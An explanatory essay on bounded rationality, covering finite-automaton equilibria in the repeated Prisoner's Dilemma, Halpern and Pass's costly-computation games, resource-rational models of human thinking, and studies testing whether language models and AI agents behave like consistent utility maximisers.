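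In one simulation, the risky act paid 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, and conditions switched between the two once every thousand rounds on average. An agent that always knew whether times were good would have averaged 0.5 a round. A program with five memory states averaged more than 0.4, and one with only two averaged more than 0.15.

Proofs of exact optimality cover lists of ready-made procedures, schedules of runs, and agents with a few memory settings in a simple world. For richer problems, the results are approximations, guarantees that depend on a faster machine, or proofs that the best program is hard to find, and none identifies the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory.

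## Limited agents in games

The chance of rain does not depend on what the walker plans to do, but another person's choice may. What he does may depend on what he expects the walker to do, which may depend in turn on what she expects of him. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could get a higher expected utility by switching strategies while the others kept theirs.

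A limit on memory or computing time can only lower the best result an agent can achieve on its own. In a game, such a limit can change which behaviour is rational, and sometimes it leaves every player better off.

### Counting to the last round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

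| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more unit of utility whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although they would both be better off if they both cooperated.

If both players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, both should defect in the last one, because nothing follows it. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens before, neither gains anything by cooperating in round 99, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning is called backward induction. Every Nash equilibrium of the game leads to constant defection, which gives each player 100 points instead of the 300 they would get if both always cooperated.

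The argument assumes that the players can use any strategy. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, remarks that the number of possible strategies for 100 rounds has more digits than all the world's books have letters. His earlier paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), kept the assumption that players strictly maximise utility but limited how complex their strategies could be. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states, like the juror with five. The automaton's input in each round is the opponent's move.

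Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It needs only two memory states, one for each move. Two players who both use it score 300 each. The only way to do better against it is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which scores 301. Tit for tat replies the same way to each cooperation, so the player has to keep track of the rounds in its own memory, which takes 100 states. A machine with fewer states would return to an earlier one before the last round and keep cooperating. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* gives the general result that tit for tat is in equilibrium with itself if both machines have at least two memory states but fewer than the number of rounds.

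Machines with more memory can count to the end, but Neyman proved that near-cooperation is still possible in long games. For any whole number k, and any game whose number of rounds T is large enough, it is sufficient that both machines have between

T^(1/k) and T^k

memory states. There is then an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation. If k is 10, for example, each player averages at least 2.9 a round, even if the machines have T¹⁰ memory states, far more than they need to count to T.

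This equilibrium works by using up the memory that a player would need for counting. In a version that the computer scientists Papadimitriou and Yannakakis published in 1994, each player starts with a random sequence of moves, called a business card. After some rounds that even out the scores, the players cooperate for a while, then play back a combination of the two cards to prove that they remember them. They repeat this cycle until the game ends, and if one player departs from it, the other defects in every later round.

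If a card has 20 moves, there are about a million possible cards, and a machine needs separate memory states for each one to record which it received. To count the rounds as well, it would need a separate count for every card. It could free memory for some counts by not recording some of the cards, but gaining one extra point in the last round doesn't make up for the risk of long-lasting defection.

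According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that if two machines playing an n-round prisoner's dilemma each have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ memory states, constant defection is the only equilibrium, as it is without memory limits. For 100 rounds, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states. If the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, long games have equilibria close to full cooperation. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that limiting only one of the machines in this way is enough.

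An agent on its own can't be worse off with more memory, because it can leave the extra memory unused. But in this game, two players with unlimited memory get 1 a round each, while players who know that both are limited can get nearly 3. Russell and Subramanian consider Neyman's theorem essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. The theorem shows that limited players can rationally cooperate, but they may not, because constant defection takes only one memory state and is always an equilibrium too.

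### When every memory state has a cost

Neyman's players can use memory freely up to a limit. Rubinstein's (1986) *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* instead allows machines of any finite size but penalises players for each memory state they maintain. The game never ends, and players care about their long-run average payoff. The penalty is so small that they prefer a smaller machine only when it earns the same average.

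If players have no reason to limit their memory, two of them can cooperate by each threatening to defect forever once the other defects. If the threat works, neither player ever uses the memory state for punishment. A player who prefers to use less memory can then drop that state without lowering their payoff in the game, which lets the other player defect safely. Tit for tat fails for the same reason.

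Rubinstein also allows players to change machines during the game, so they can drop a memory state they no longer need. He proved that they must then end up either defecting forever or repeating a cycle in which exactly one of them cooperates each round. In the simplest such cycle, they take turns cooperating, for an average payoff of 2 each. Each player defects until the other cooperates, then cooperates once in return. If the other doesn't cooperate when due, the player stays in the same memory state and keeps defecting, so punishment needs no memory state that the players don't already use.

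The result changes if players choose their machines once and for all. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) describes an equilibrium from Rubinstein's later work with Dilip Abreu. Both players defect in the first round, to show that they can punish, and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 3 each. Neither can drop the memory state for punishment, because the other's machine starts to cooperate only after its opponent defects. Against this machine, a player who always cooperated would get nothing, and one who always defected would average 2.5.

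### Choosing a program and paying to run it

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) develop a more general theory in which each player chooses a program that receives the player's private information and outputs an act. A player's utility depends on everyone's acts and on the complexity of the programs. Complexity may mean running time, memory, the length of the program or its use of random numbers. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no player would do better by choosing a different program.

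In their first example, a single player may again bet on whether a number is prime, this time a random odd one. A right answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. If computing is free, she should always work out the answer, however long the number is. If computing isn't free, she should do this only when it costs less than $1. Suppose it costs 10 cents to test a 25-digit number, and the cost rises eightfold each time the length doubles. Testing a 50-digit number then costs 80 cents and leaves her with $1.20, so she should test it. Testing a 100-digit number costs $6.40, so she should pass.

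For a player who doesn't compute, guessing is sometimes better than passing. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer, and only about one in 1,150 odd numbers with 1,000 digits is prime. With numbers that long, she is still right not to compute, but answering "not prime" without any test is better than passing because it wins about $1.13 on average.

### A game with no equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium of the ordinary game is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises.

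This game has no equilibrium. Before costs, a random mixture of moves earns an average of what the individual moves would earn. At least one fixed move therefore earns at least as much as the mixture and costs 1 less, so neither player can be randomising in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, a player who isn't winning can do better by switching to the move that beats the other's.

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. His theorem assumes that a mixture of moves is worth exactly the average of those moves, so a player who is indifferent between several moves is also willing to mix them. If randomising itself lowers the player's payoff, a mixture is worth less than that average.

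Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising is free. Their theorem covers games where each player has finitely many deterministic programs and finitely many possible pieces of private information, and where a computer can calculate the probabilities and payoffs to any accuracy. The proof treats each program as a move in an ordinary game, with payoffs that account for the computation it uses. This game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The proof must then show that a machine can choose programs with the required probabilities, which isn't obvious because in some games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

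It may be reasonable to assume that randomising takes no computation, even if people randomise badly. Robert Aumann interpreted the probabilities in an equilibrium as the other players' beliefs about a player's move. On that interpretation, each player can make a fixed move instead of randomising.

Even when coin tosses don't reduce a player's utility, a time limit can remove the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, where each move has probability one third. A player can achieve these probabilities by tossing a coin twice and playing rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails, she starts again, so there is no limit on how many tosses she may need. With at most m tosses, the probability of each move is a whole number divided by 2ᵐ, which can't equal one third.

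The missing equilibrium hardly matters in this case, because if the player gives up after 10,000 tails and plays rock, her opponent can gain only a minute amount by exploiting the bias. In the version where randomising lowers a player's payoff by 1, however, some player can always gain at least 1 by changing programs, as much as a win is worth.

Players also don't need perfect randomness if predicting them takes effort. Halpern and Pass model a tennis server who uses a short random sequence to generate a much longer one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the game has an equilibrium in which the receiver doesn't try to predict the serves, because the small advantage isn't worth the computation.

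### Do the results depend on the model?

Critics can object that a theorist who is free to choose the penalties for computation can justify any behaviour. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any combination of strategies that programs can carry out becomes an equilibrium if the penalty for every alternative is large enough. They also assume that players know the penalty for each program and can find the best program without being penalised for the search.

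Models of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma give conflicting results. A tiny payoff penalty for memory rules out cooperation if players can change machines during the game, but not if they can't. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) prove that if memory carries a penalty and players can randomise over machines, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves is again possible.

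The equilibria with business cards are also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that they produce cooperation by using up the machine's capacity on a complicated pattern, which would break down if there were any noise. If each move had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, at least one of the first 100 moves would probably go wrong, and the players would then defect for the rest of the game.

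Cooperation can also arise when the players use different kinds of machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) finds an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in almost every round when one uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. This result also assumes a limit on the machines' complexity.

Charging players for memory can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when the number of rounds is fixed. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so it can play tit for tat without memory. To defect only in the last round, however, it must count rounds, which does take memory. Later rounds are discounted by a factor δ between 0.5 and 1, and with the payoffs in the example, defecting in the last of N rounds gains 2 × δᴺ. If using memory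 costs at least that much and there are more than two rounds, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat. When δ is 0.9, 10 rounds require a cost of about 0.7, while a cost of 0.00006 is enough for 100 rounds.

Rubinstein's reply to the general objection is that every economic model makes very special assumptions, including those with fully rational players. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks unlimited computation is a neutral starting point, but it doesn't help to choose between conflicting models. One plausible model is enough to show that limits can change which behaviour is rational, but predicting whether two particular players will cooperate requires knowing what limits or costs they face.

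Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment that could provide some of this information. People would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a counter showing how many rounds remain, like the lap counters used in competitive swimming. If they behaved differently with the counter, this would suggest that they had found keeping track of the round burdensome.

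## Resource rationality and the evidence from people and AI systems

The designer of a chess program can find out how fast its machine is and how much memory it has. Psychologists have no such specification for the human mind, and have to infer its limits from what people do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to do this by assuming that people make the best use of whatever limited resources they have. A way of thinking is resource-rational if, among all those the person's brain can carry out, it has the highest value of

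expected utility of the result − expected cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths based resource rationality on bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian started with a known machine, whereas Lieder and Griffiths start with behaviour and try to discover the program behind it. They guess which problem the mind is solving, which methods it could use and what resources each would use, then work out the best method and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise the guesses.

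Unlike bounded optimality, resource rationality includes a separate penalty for thinking. A resource-rational model usually covers one task at a time, so it has to account for the time and attention the task takes from everything else. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) accordingly includes a penalty for using cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. If a model covered everything a brain does in a lifetime, much of that penalty would be unnecessary.

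The Rubik's cube illustrates how resource rationality explains behaviour. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a computer can solve any cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a gigantic table. Nobody could memorise that table, so the fastest people use methods that take about 50 moves but fit in a short booklet.

### A cost measured in information

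To make predictions, a model has to specify the cost of thinking. Ortega and colleagues measure it by how far thinking moves the agent away from what it would have done by default. Let q(a) be the probability that the agent takes act a without thinking, and p(a) the probability that it takes a after thinking. The agent chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

The second sum is zero if thinking changes nothing, and it grows as the agent concentrates on acts that it would rarely have taken by default. The number β sets how cheap thinking is. The best choice probabilities are

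p(a) = q(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one act has utility 1, another has utility 0, and the agent's default is to choose each with equal probability. At β = 0 the agent follows this default, and as β grows it approaches perfect maximisation. Ortega and colleagues also describe a search that produces these probabilities. The agent draws an act at random from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β × (U − 1)), where U is the act's utility and 1 is the highest utility available. If it rejects the act, it draws again.

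| β | Chance of taking the better act | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.76 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.99 |

An agent with a β of 2 takes the worse act about one time in eight. Each of these choices looks like a mistake to an onlooker, but the extra computation needed to avoid them would outweigh the benefit to the agent.

The same search works with many options. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, the utilities of a million options were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. A random pick is worth 0.33 on average. The formula implies that this average rises to 0.76 with about 9 draws, 0.89 with about 19, and 0.95 with about 39.

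The default can represent habit. If the agent with a β of 2 would take the worse act 90 per cent of the time without thinking, it still takes that act 55 per cent of the time after thinking.

This is a convenient measure of effort but a strange one for calculations, because it depends on how much the probabilities of the agent's answers change and not on how many steps the agent takes. Suppose an agent starts with no idea what some digit of π is and ends up naming the right one with certainty. The formula gives ln 10, or about 2.3, whether it was the 12th digit or the 87,653rd.

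Economists have a closely related theory, rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced around 2003. Its agents give up some utility to learn about the state of the world. When the utility they give up is proportional to the information they take in, their choices in each state follow the same formula. But the default must now equal the agent's own average behaviour over all states, instead of being given in advance. A shopper may therefore never consider a brand that is occasionally the best, because checking for those occasions takes more effort than it is worth.

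The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference, which uses similar mathematics but has no separate utility function. It represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over future observations, with preferred observations more probable. The agent favours policies it expects to produce those observations or reduce its uncertainty. Lieder and Griffiths list Friston's underlying principle among the frameworks that guide psychologists' hypotheses. Active inference overlaps with resource rationality when a model also penalises departures from habit, but a preference for informative observations is not in itself a penalty on thinking.

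### Deciding from one sample

People often choose each option in proportion to its probability of being right. If the left-hand option is right 70 per cent of the time, they choose it about 70 per cent of the time, though they would be right more often if they always chose it. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues argued that this can be an efficient way to decide.

Suppose someone doesn't directly know that the left-hand option has a 70 per cent chance of being right, but she can imagine possible outcomes, and that option is right in 70 per cent of them. Each imagined outcome is one mental sample. If she relies on a single sample, she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With more samples, she can choose the option that is right in the majority of them. Suppose also that each sample takes one unit of time, carrying out the choice takes 20 units, and she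 faces a long series of such choices.

| Samples per choice | Chance of being right | Right choices per 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 58% | 2.76 |
| 3 | 61% | 2.67 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.54 |

One sample is best here, and remains best if carrying out the choice takes between about 6 and 33 times as long as taking a sample. If acting is quicker, she should guess without sampling, and if it is slower, she should take more samples.

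Vul and colleagues calculated what would be efficient. Their result removes a reason for calling people irrational when they match probabilities, but it doesn't establish that they decide by sampling. Someone who matches because she is looking for a pattern in the sequence would make similar choices.

### Watching people plan

In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues observed people's thinking more directly. Participants planned routes through a branching network in which each location carried a gain or a loss. Each amount stayed hidden until the participant clicked on its location, and every click reduced the participant's earnings. The clicks therefore recorded which possibilities people considered, in what order, and when they stopped.

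Because the researchers had set the price of a click, they could work out the best policy for clicking, which is a small version of the problem of valuing computation. Familiar shortcuts, such as always exploring the most promising route next, were nearly optimal in some networks and poor in others. People changed their strategy to suit the network. Overall, their behaviour was closer to the optimal policy than to any single shortcut, though it also departed from that policy in systematic ways.

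This is stronger evidence for resource rationality than a model's fit to people's final choices, because the order of the clicks gives the theory many more chances to fail. But the evidence is about clicks, and thinking ahead in one's head may make demands that clicking doesn't. Callaway and colleagues suggest that other mental limits they hadn't identified might explain the departures.

### Risky choices without the risk

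Economists usually attribute odd choices between lotteries to odd tastes for risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the same oddities appear when there is no risk. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery condition, the computer would open one box at random and pay its contents. In the other condition, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it would open all the boxes and pay the average. The mirror of this set pays $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values it at any other amount is giving money away.

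The experiment included 673 people, 184 of them in the main version. Each participant valued the same 12 sets under both rules, in random order, by choosing repeatedly between the boxes and a sum of money that rose in one-dollar steps.

People in such experiments tend to undervalue likely gains and overvalue unlikely ones, and do the reverse with losses. They also give losses more weight than gains. Oprea found both patterns in the mirrors, about as strongly as in the lotteries where gains and losses were separate. People who showed the patterns most strongly in one condition tended to do so in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what theorists have called attitudes to risk is mistakes in adding up something complicated.

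The first pattern could come from a simple mistake, such as people giving answers 40 per cent of the way from the correct value to the middle of the range.

| Set of boxes | Correct value | Value given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes with $25 | $2.50 | $6.50 |
| 90 boxes with $25 | $22.50 | $18.50 |
| 10 boxes with −$25 | −$2.50 | −$6.50 |
| 90 boxes with −$25 | −$22.50 | −$18.50 |

Someone with only a rough impression of the right answer might sensibly give a more moderate answer than that impression suggests, because an extreme impression is more likely to be an error than a moderate one. But the averages would be exactly the same if 60 per cent of people answered perfectly and 40 per cent answered at random.

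Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) raised roughly this worry in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They reanalysed the data and found that 75 per cent of participants had made at least one error on the questions testing whether they understood the instructions. These participants also preferred plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues argue that participants' confusion produced the match between lotteries and mirrors. Data Colada, a research-methods blog that Simonsohn helps to write, adds that the original paper doesn't explain how complexity would lead to this particular pattern.

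Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, says that the effect disappears only if one both drops that 75 per cent of participants and looks at the median. Among the remaining quarter, the mean value of the mirrors still shows it. The mean and median also differ in the imaginary group with 40 per cent random answers, where the mean for the 90 boxes is $18.50 but the median is the correct $22.50. A shifted mean with an accurate median suggests that some people make large errors, while the typical person who understood the instructions does not.

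The experiment does show that some people misprice guaranteed sums in ways that resemble an attitude to risk. A utility curve can't explain a mistake about a guaranteed $22.50, so utilities fitted to people's choices between lotteries may partly reflect arithmetic errors. Researchers still dispute how much of ordinary risk aversion these mistakes explain. Oprea accepts that the mistakes may be optimal once the effort of calculating is taken into account, but the experiment didn't measure that effort.

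### Fitting the costs to the behaviour

Resource rationality faces the same objection as Halpern and Pass's theory of games, that theorists can make any behaviour optimal if they are free to choose the penalties for computation. If someone always takes the first option she sees, a theorist can explain this by assuming a large penalty for looking at a second one. Ortega and colleagues accept the general point that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximises.

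The reply is that costs have to stay the same from one case to the next. If a person chooses the better of two acts 88 per cent of the time when it is better by one unit, the information-cost formula with an even default gives her a β of 2. If nothing else changes, she should choose the better act 98 per cent of the time when the difference is two units, and 73 per cent when it is half a unit. If she stays at 88 per cent throughout, the model is wrong. Researchers can also set the cost themselves, as Callaway and colleagues did, or change it by imposing a deadline, and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

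This answers the objection for models that make such predictions in advance. The objection still applies when a model's author adds a new cost after each failure, and the method of revising guesses until they fit encourages this. Lieder and Griffiths are right that "bounded rationality", used loosely and without stated limits, is compatible with any number of ways of thinking. Their theory is more precise only once someone has specified the methods and the costs.

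### When simple rules predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses all the evidence. He therefore rejects the assumption that people who use simple rules give up accuracy to save effort. People can use one such rule, take-the-best, to judge which of two cities is larger. They check one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable one, such as whether a city is a national capital, and decide as soon as a clue favours one city.

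In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the take-the-best rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 real-world problems. When both methods were fitted to all the data, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On cases left out of the fitting, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best only to 71. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, and regression used 7.7.

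Regression did worse because it had to estimate many weights from few cases, so it partly fitted chance patterns in the sample. Suppose a simple rule has a fixed squared error of 4, while a flexible method has no built-in error but has a squared estimation error of 30 divided by the number of cases. With 5 cases the flexible method's error is 6, so the simple rule is more accurate, but with 10 cases that error falls to 3 and the flexible method becomes more accurate.

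Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal, for example, reported in 2009 that none of 14 models for choosing an optimal investment portfolio consistently beat dividing the money equally among the assets. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split.

These results count against methods that treat estimates from a small sample as the true values. They don't refute expected-utility theory, under which an agent should also allow for her uncertainty about the estimates. If she had little data, even an agent with sensible prior beliefs and unlimited computing power would divide her money almost equally.

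Gigerenzer's strongest point is about where a sensible prior comes from. Savage thought expected-utility theory applies properly only to problems small enough to treat in full. For larger problems, nobody knows which method is optimal, and we may learn more by comparing simple rules on real problems than by deriving an optimum from assumptions that nobody can check. Resource rationality can then be used more narrowly, to explain why a particular rule works where it does.

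### Do language models have a utility function?

AI systems can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so researchers can test their consistency far more thoroughly than people's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

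They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

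The more capable the language model, the better these utilities fitted its choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly selected triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as capability increased. This held even when the question did not state the probabilities, such as one that named the winning party in an election but not the candidate.

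That is good evidence that the larger models' answers are orderly. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are complete, since Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness and gave the models no way to decline the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested one of their most widely discussed findings, that some models implicitly value lives in some countries far above lives in others. The scores were much more uniform across countries when the answer scale had a neutral midpoint, and a ranking reappeared when it didn't.

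If the model had been indifferent, it could have chosen each option equally often, and the fitted utilities would have been equal. The forced choices therefore exposed a real regularity in its answers. But a slight tendency that appears only when the model has to break a tie is poor evidence of a goal it would sacrifice something for.

Language models have done less well on tests of other kinds of consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes recent work that tested them on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, though far fewer when the models reasoned more before answering. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the amounts of money that models state are as consistent with one another as their rankings are. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked how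 much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

Suppose the model's answers put the most the traveller would pay at $400 for one flight, which costs $300, and $500 for another, which costs $350. The second is the better bargain by $50, so its price could rise by $50 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model gives $20 when asked directly how far the price could rise, no single set of values fits its answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, especially between the two types of question, and these remained after averaging over repeated answers.

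Their test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever she buys, which is reasonable for small sums but less so for rent. They also asked the models to judge somebody else's preferences. A model that judges other people's finances badly could still have consistent aims of its own, so the result is mainly a warning to developers whose software estimates a customer's utility function from such answers.

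### From stated choices to behaviour

In Mazeika and colleagues' main test, a language model's answer had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The tasks included sorting words, inventing metaphors, answering questions from Quora and doing professional work. Again, the more capable models' choices formed fewer cycles and were more decisive. For most models, the gap between the most and least preferred types of question corresponded to choosing the favourite 97 per cent of the time.

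The models also seemed to avoid tedious work. When offered a short or a long version of the same task, they chose the short one more often if the task was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than if it was creative. This held for tasks that needed the same amount of text, so the models weren't just minimising their output. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, which makes the aversion hard to explain.

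Economists call a stable tendency to choose one task over another a revealed preference, and by that standard these models have some preferences. But the models chose only between tasks. One way to test whether an outcome matters to a model is to offer it that outcome as a reward.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) did this with seven models. The researchers first fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices about saving lives and adopting policies. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. Each model then wrote a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Language-model judges compared the entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which.

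| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome as the reward | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward or no reward | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better when something prompted them to, and the judges could detect the improvement. The outcomes the models had ranked highly had no detectable effect. The harmful causes did make a difference, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked those as causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

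If the fitted numbers were the models' utilities, and the models believed the offer, a maximiser would have tried harder for the higher-ranked outcome. One could defend the hypothesis by supposing that the disutility of extra effort exceeds the utility of the outcome. But that assumption would be made to fit the behaviour, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the models work harder when simply asked to. A simpler interpretation is that the ranking describes how the models answer one kind of question.

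Some decisions do follow a model's own estimates. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) let models decide which contracts to accept, where success earned a profit and failure made a loss. Their decisions approximately maximised the expected utility of money, with some aversion to risk, given the chances of success they reported. Such a model may still lose money if its reported chances are wrong.

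*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating all such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof that it has a stable utility function. That seems right. Even perfect consistency would not establish what goals the system has, and *Revealed Rationality* notes that a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible ends.

### Matching effort to the task

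A resource-rational agent thinks longer when thinking is worth more. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so one can partly measure this by counting the words or word fragments they produce. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the length of a reasoning model's working predicted how long people took over the same problems, both within and across seven kinds of task. Length therefore tracks difficulty to some extent. This doesn't show that the model writes the right amount, since a model that always wrote ten times too much would show the same correlation.

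Researchers at Apple reported a failure at the other extreme in June 2025. The reasoning models of the time wrote more as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi got harder, but beyond a certain difficulty they wrote less, although they had room to continue. Critics replied that some puzzles had no solution and that others required answers longer than the models could output. When an agent can't succeed, giving up early is the best use of its time, so a fall in effort isn't necessarily an error.

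For agents that use tools and edit files, the complaint is usually about waste. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway consumption of resources among the recurring failures of deployed systems. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that was told to replace one icon on a web page with another. It spent several minutes rereading the project before changing two lines. They measure such waste as

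(actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

so an agent that spends five times what it needs to scores 4.

Yin and Feng proposed that an agent should first estimate how much of a project a task involves, do the least that might work, and look further only if a check fails. On 121 simulated editing tasks, this method and the most reliable alternative both succeeded every time, but this method cost 85 per cent less. It also cost 16 per cent less than a rival method that adapted its search to the task. In a small test on real software with GPT-4o, by then an old model, agents read more than necessary, though less so than in the simulation. Yin and Feng say they compared strategies under controlled conditions and didn't measure any deployed agent.

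Their measure is strict because only someone who already knows which files matter can know the least effort that would suffice. Any other agent has to search, and some of what it reads will turn out to be useless, so even the best possible policy can score above zero. A fairer benchmark would be the best policy for an agent that starts with the same information. Callaway and colleagues judged people's clicks this way.
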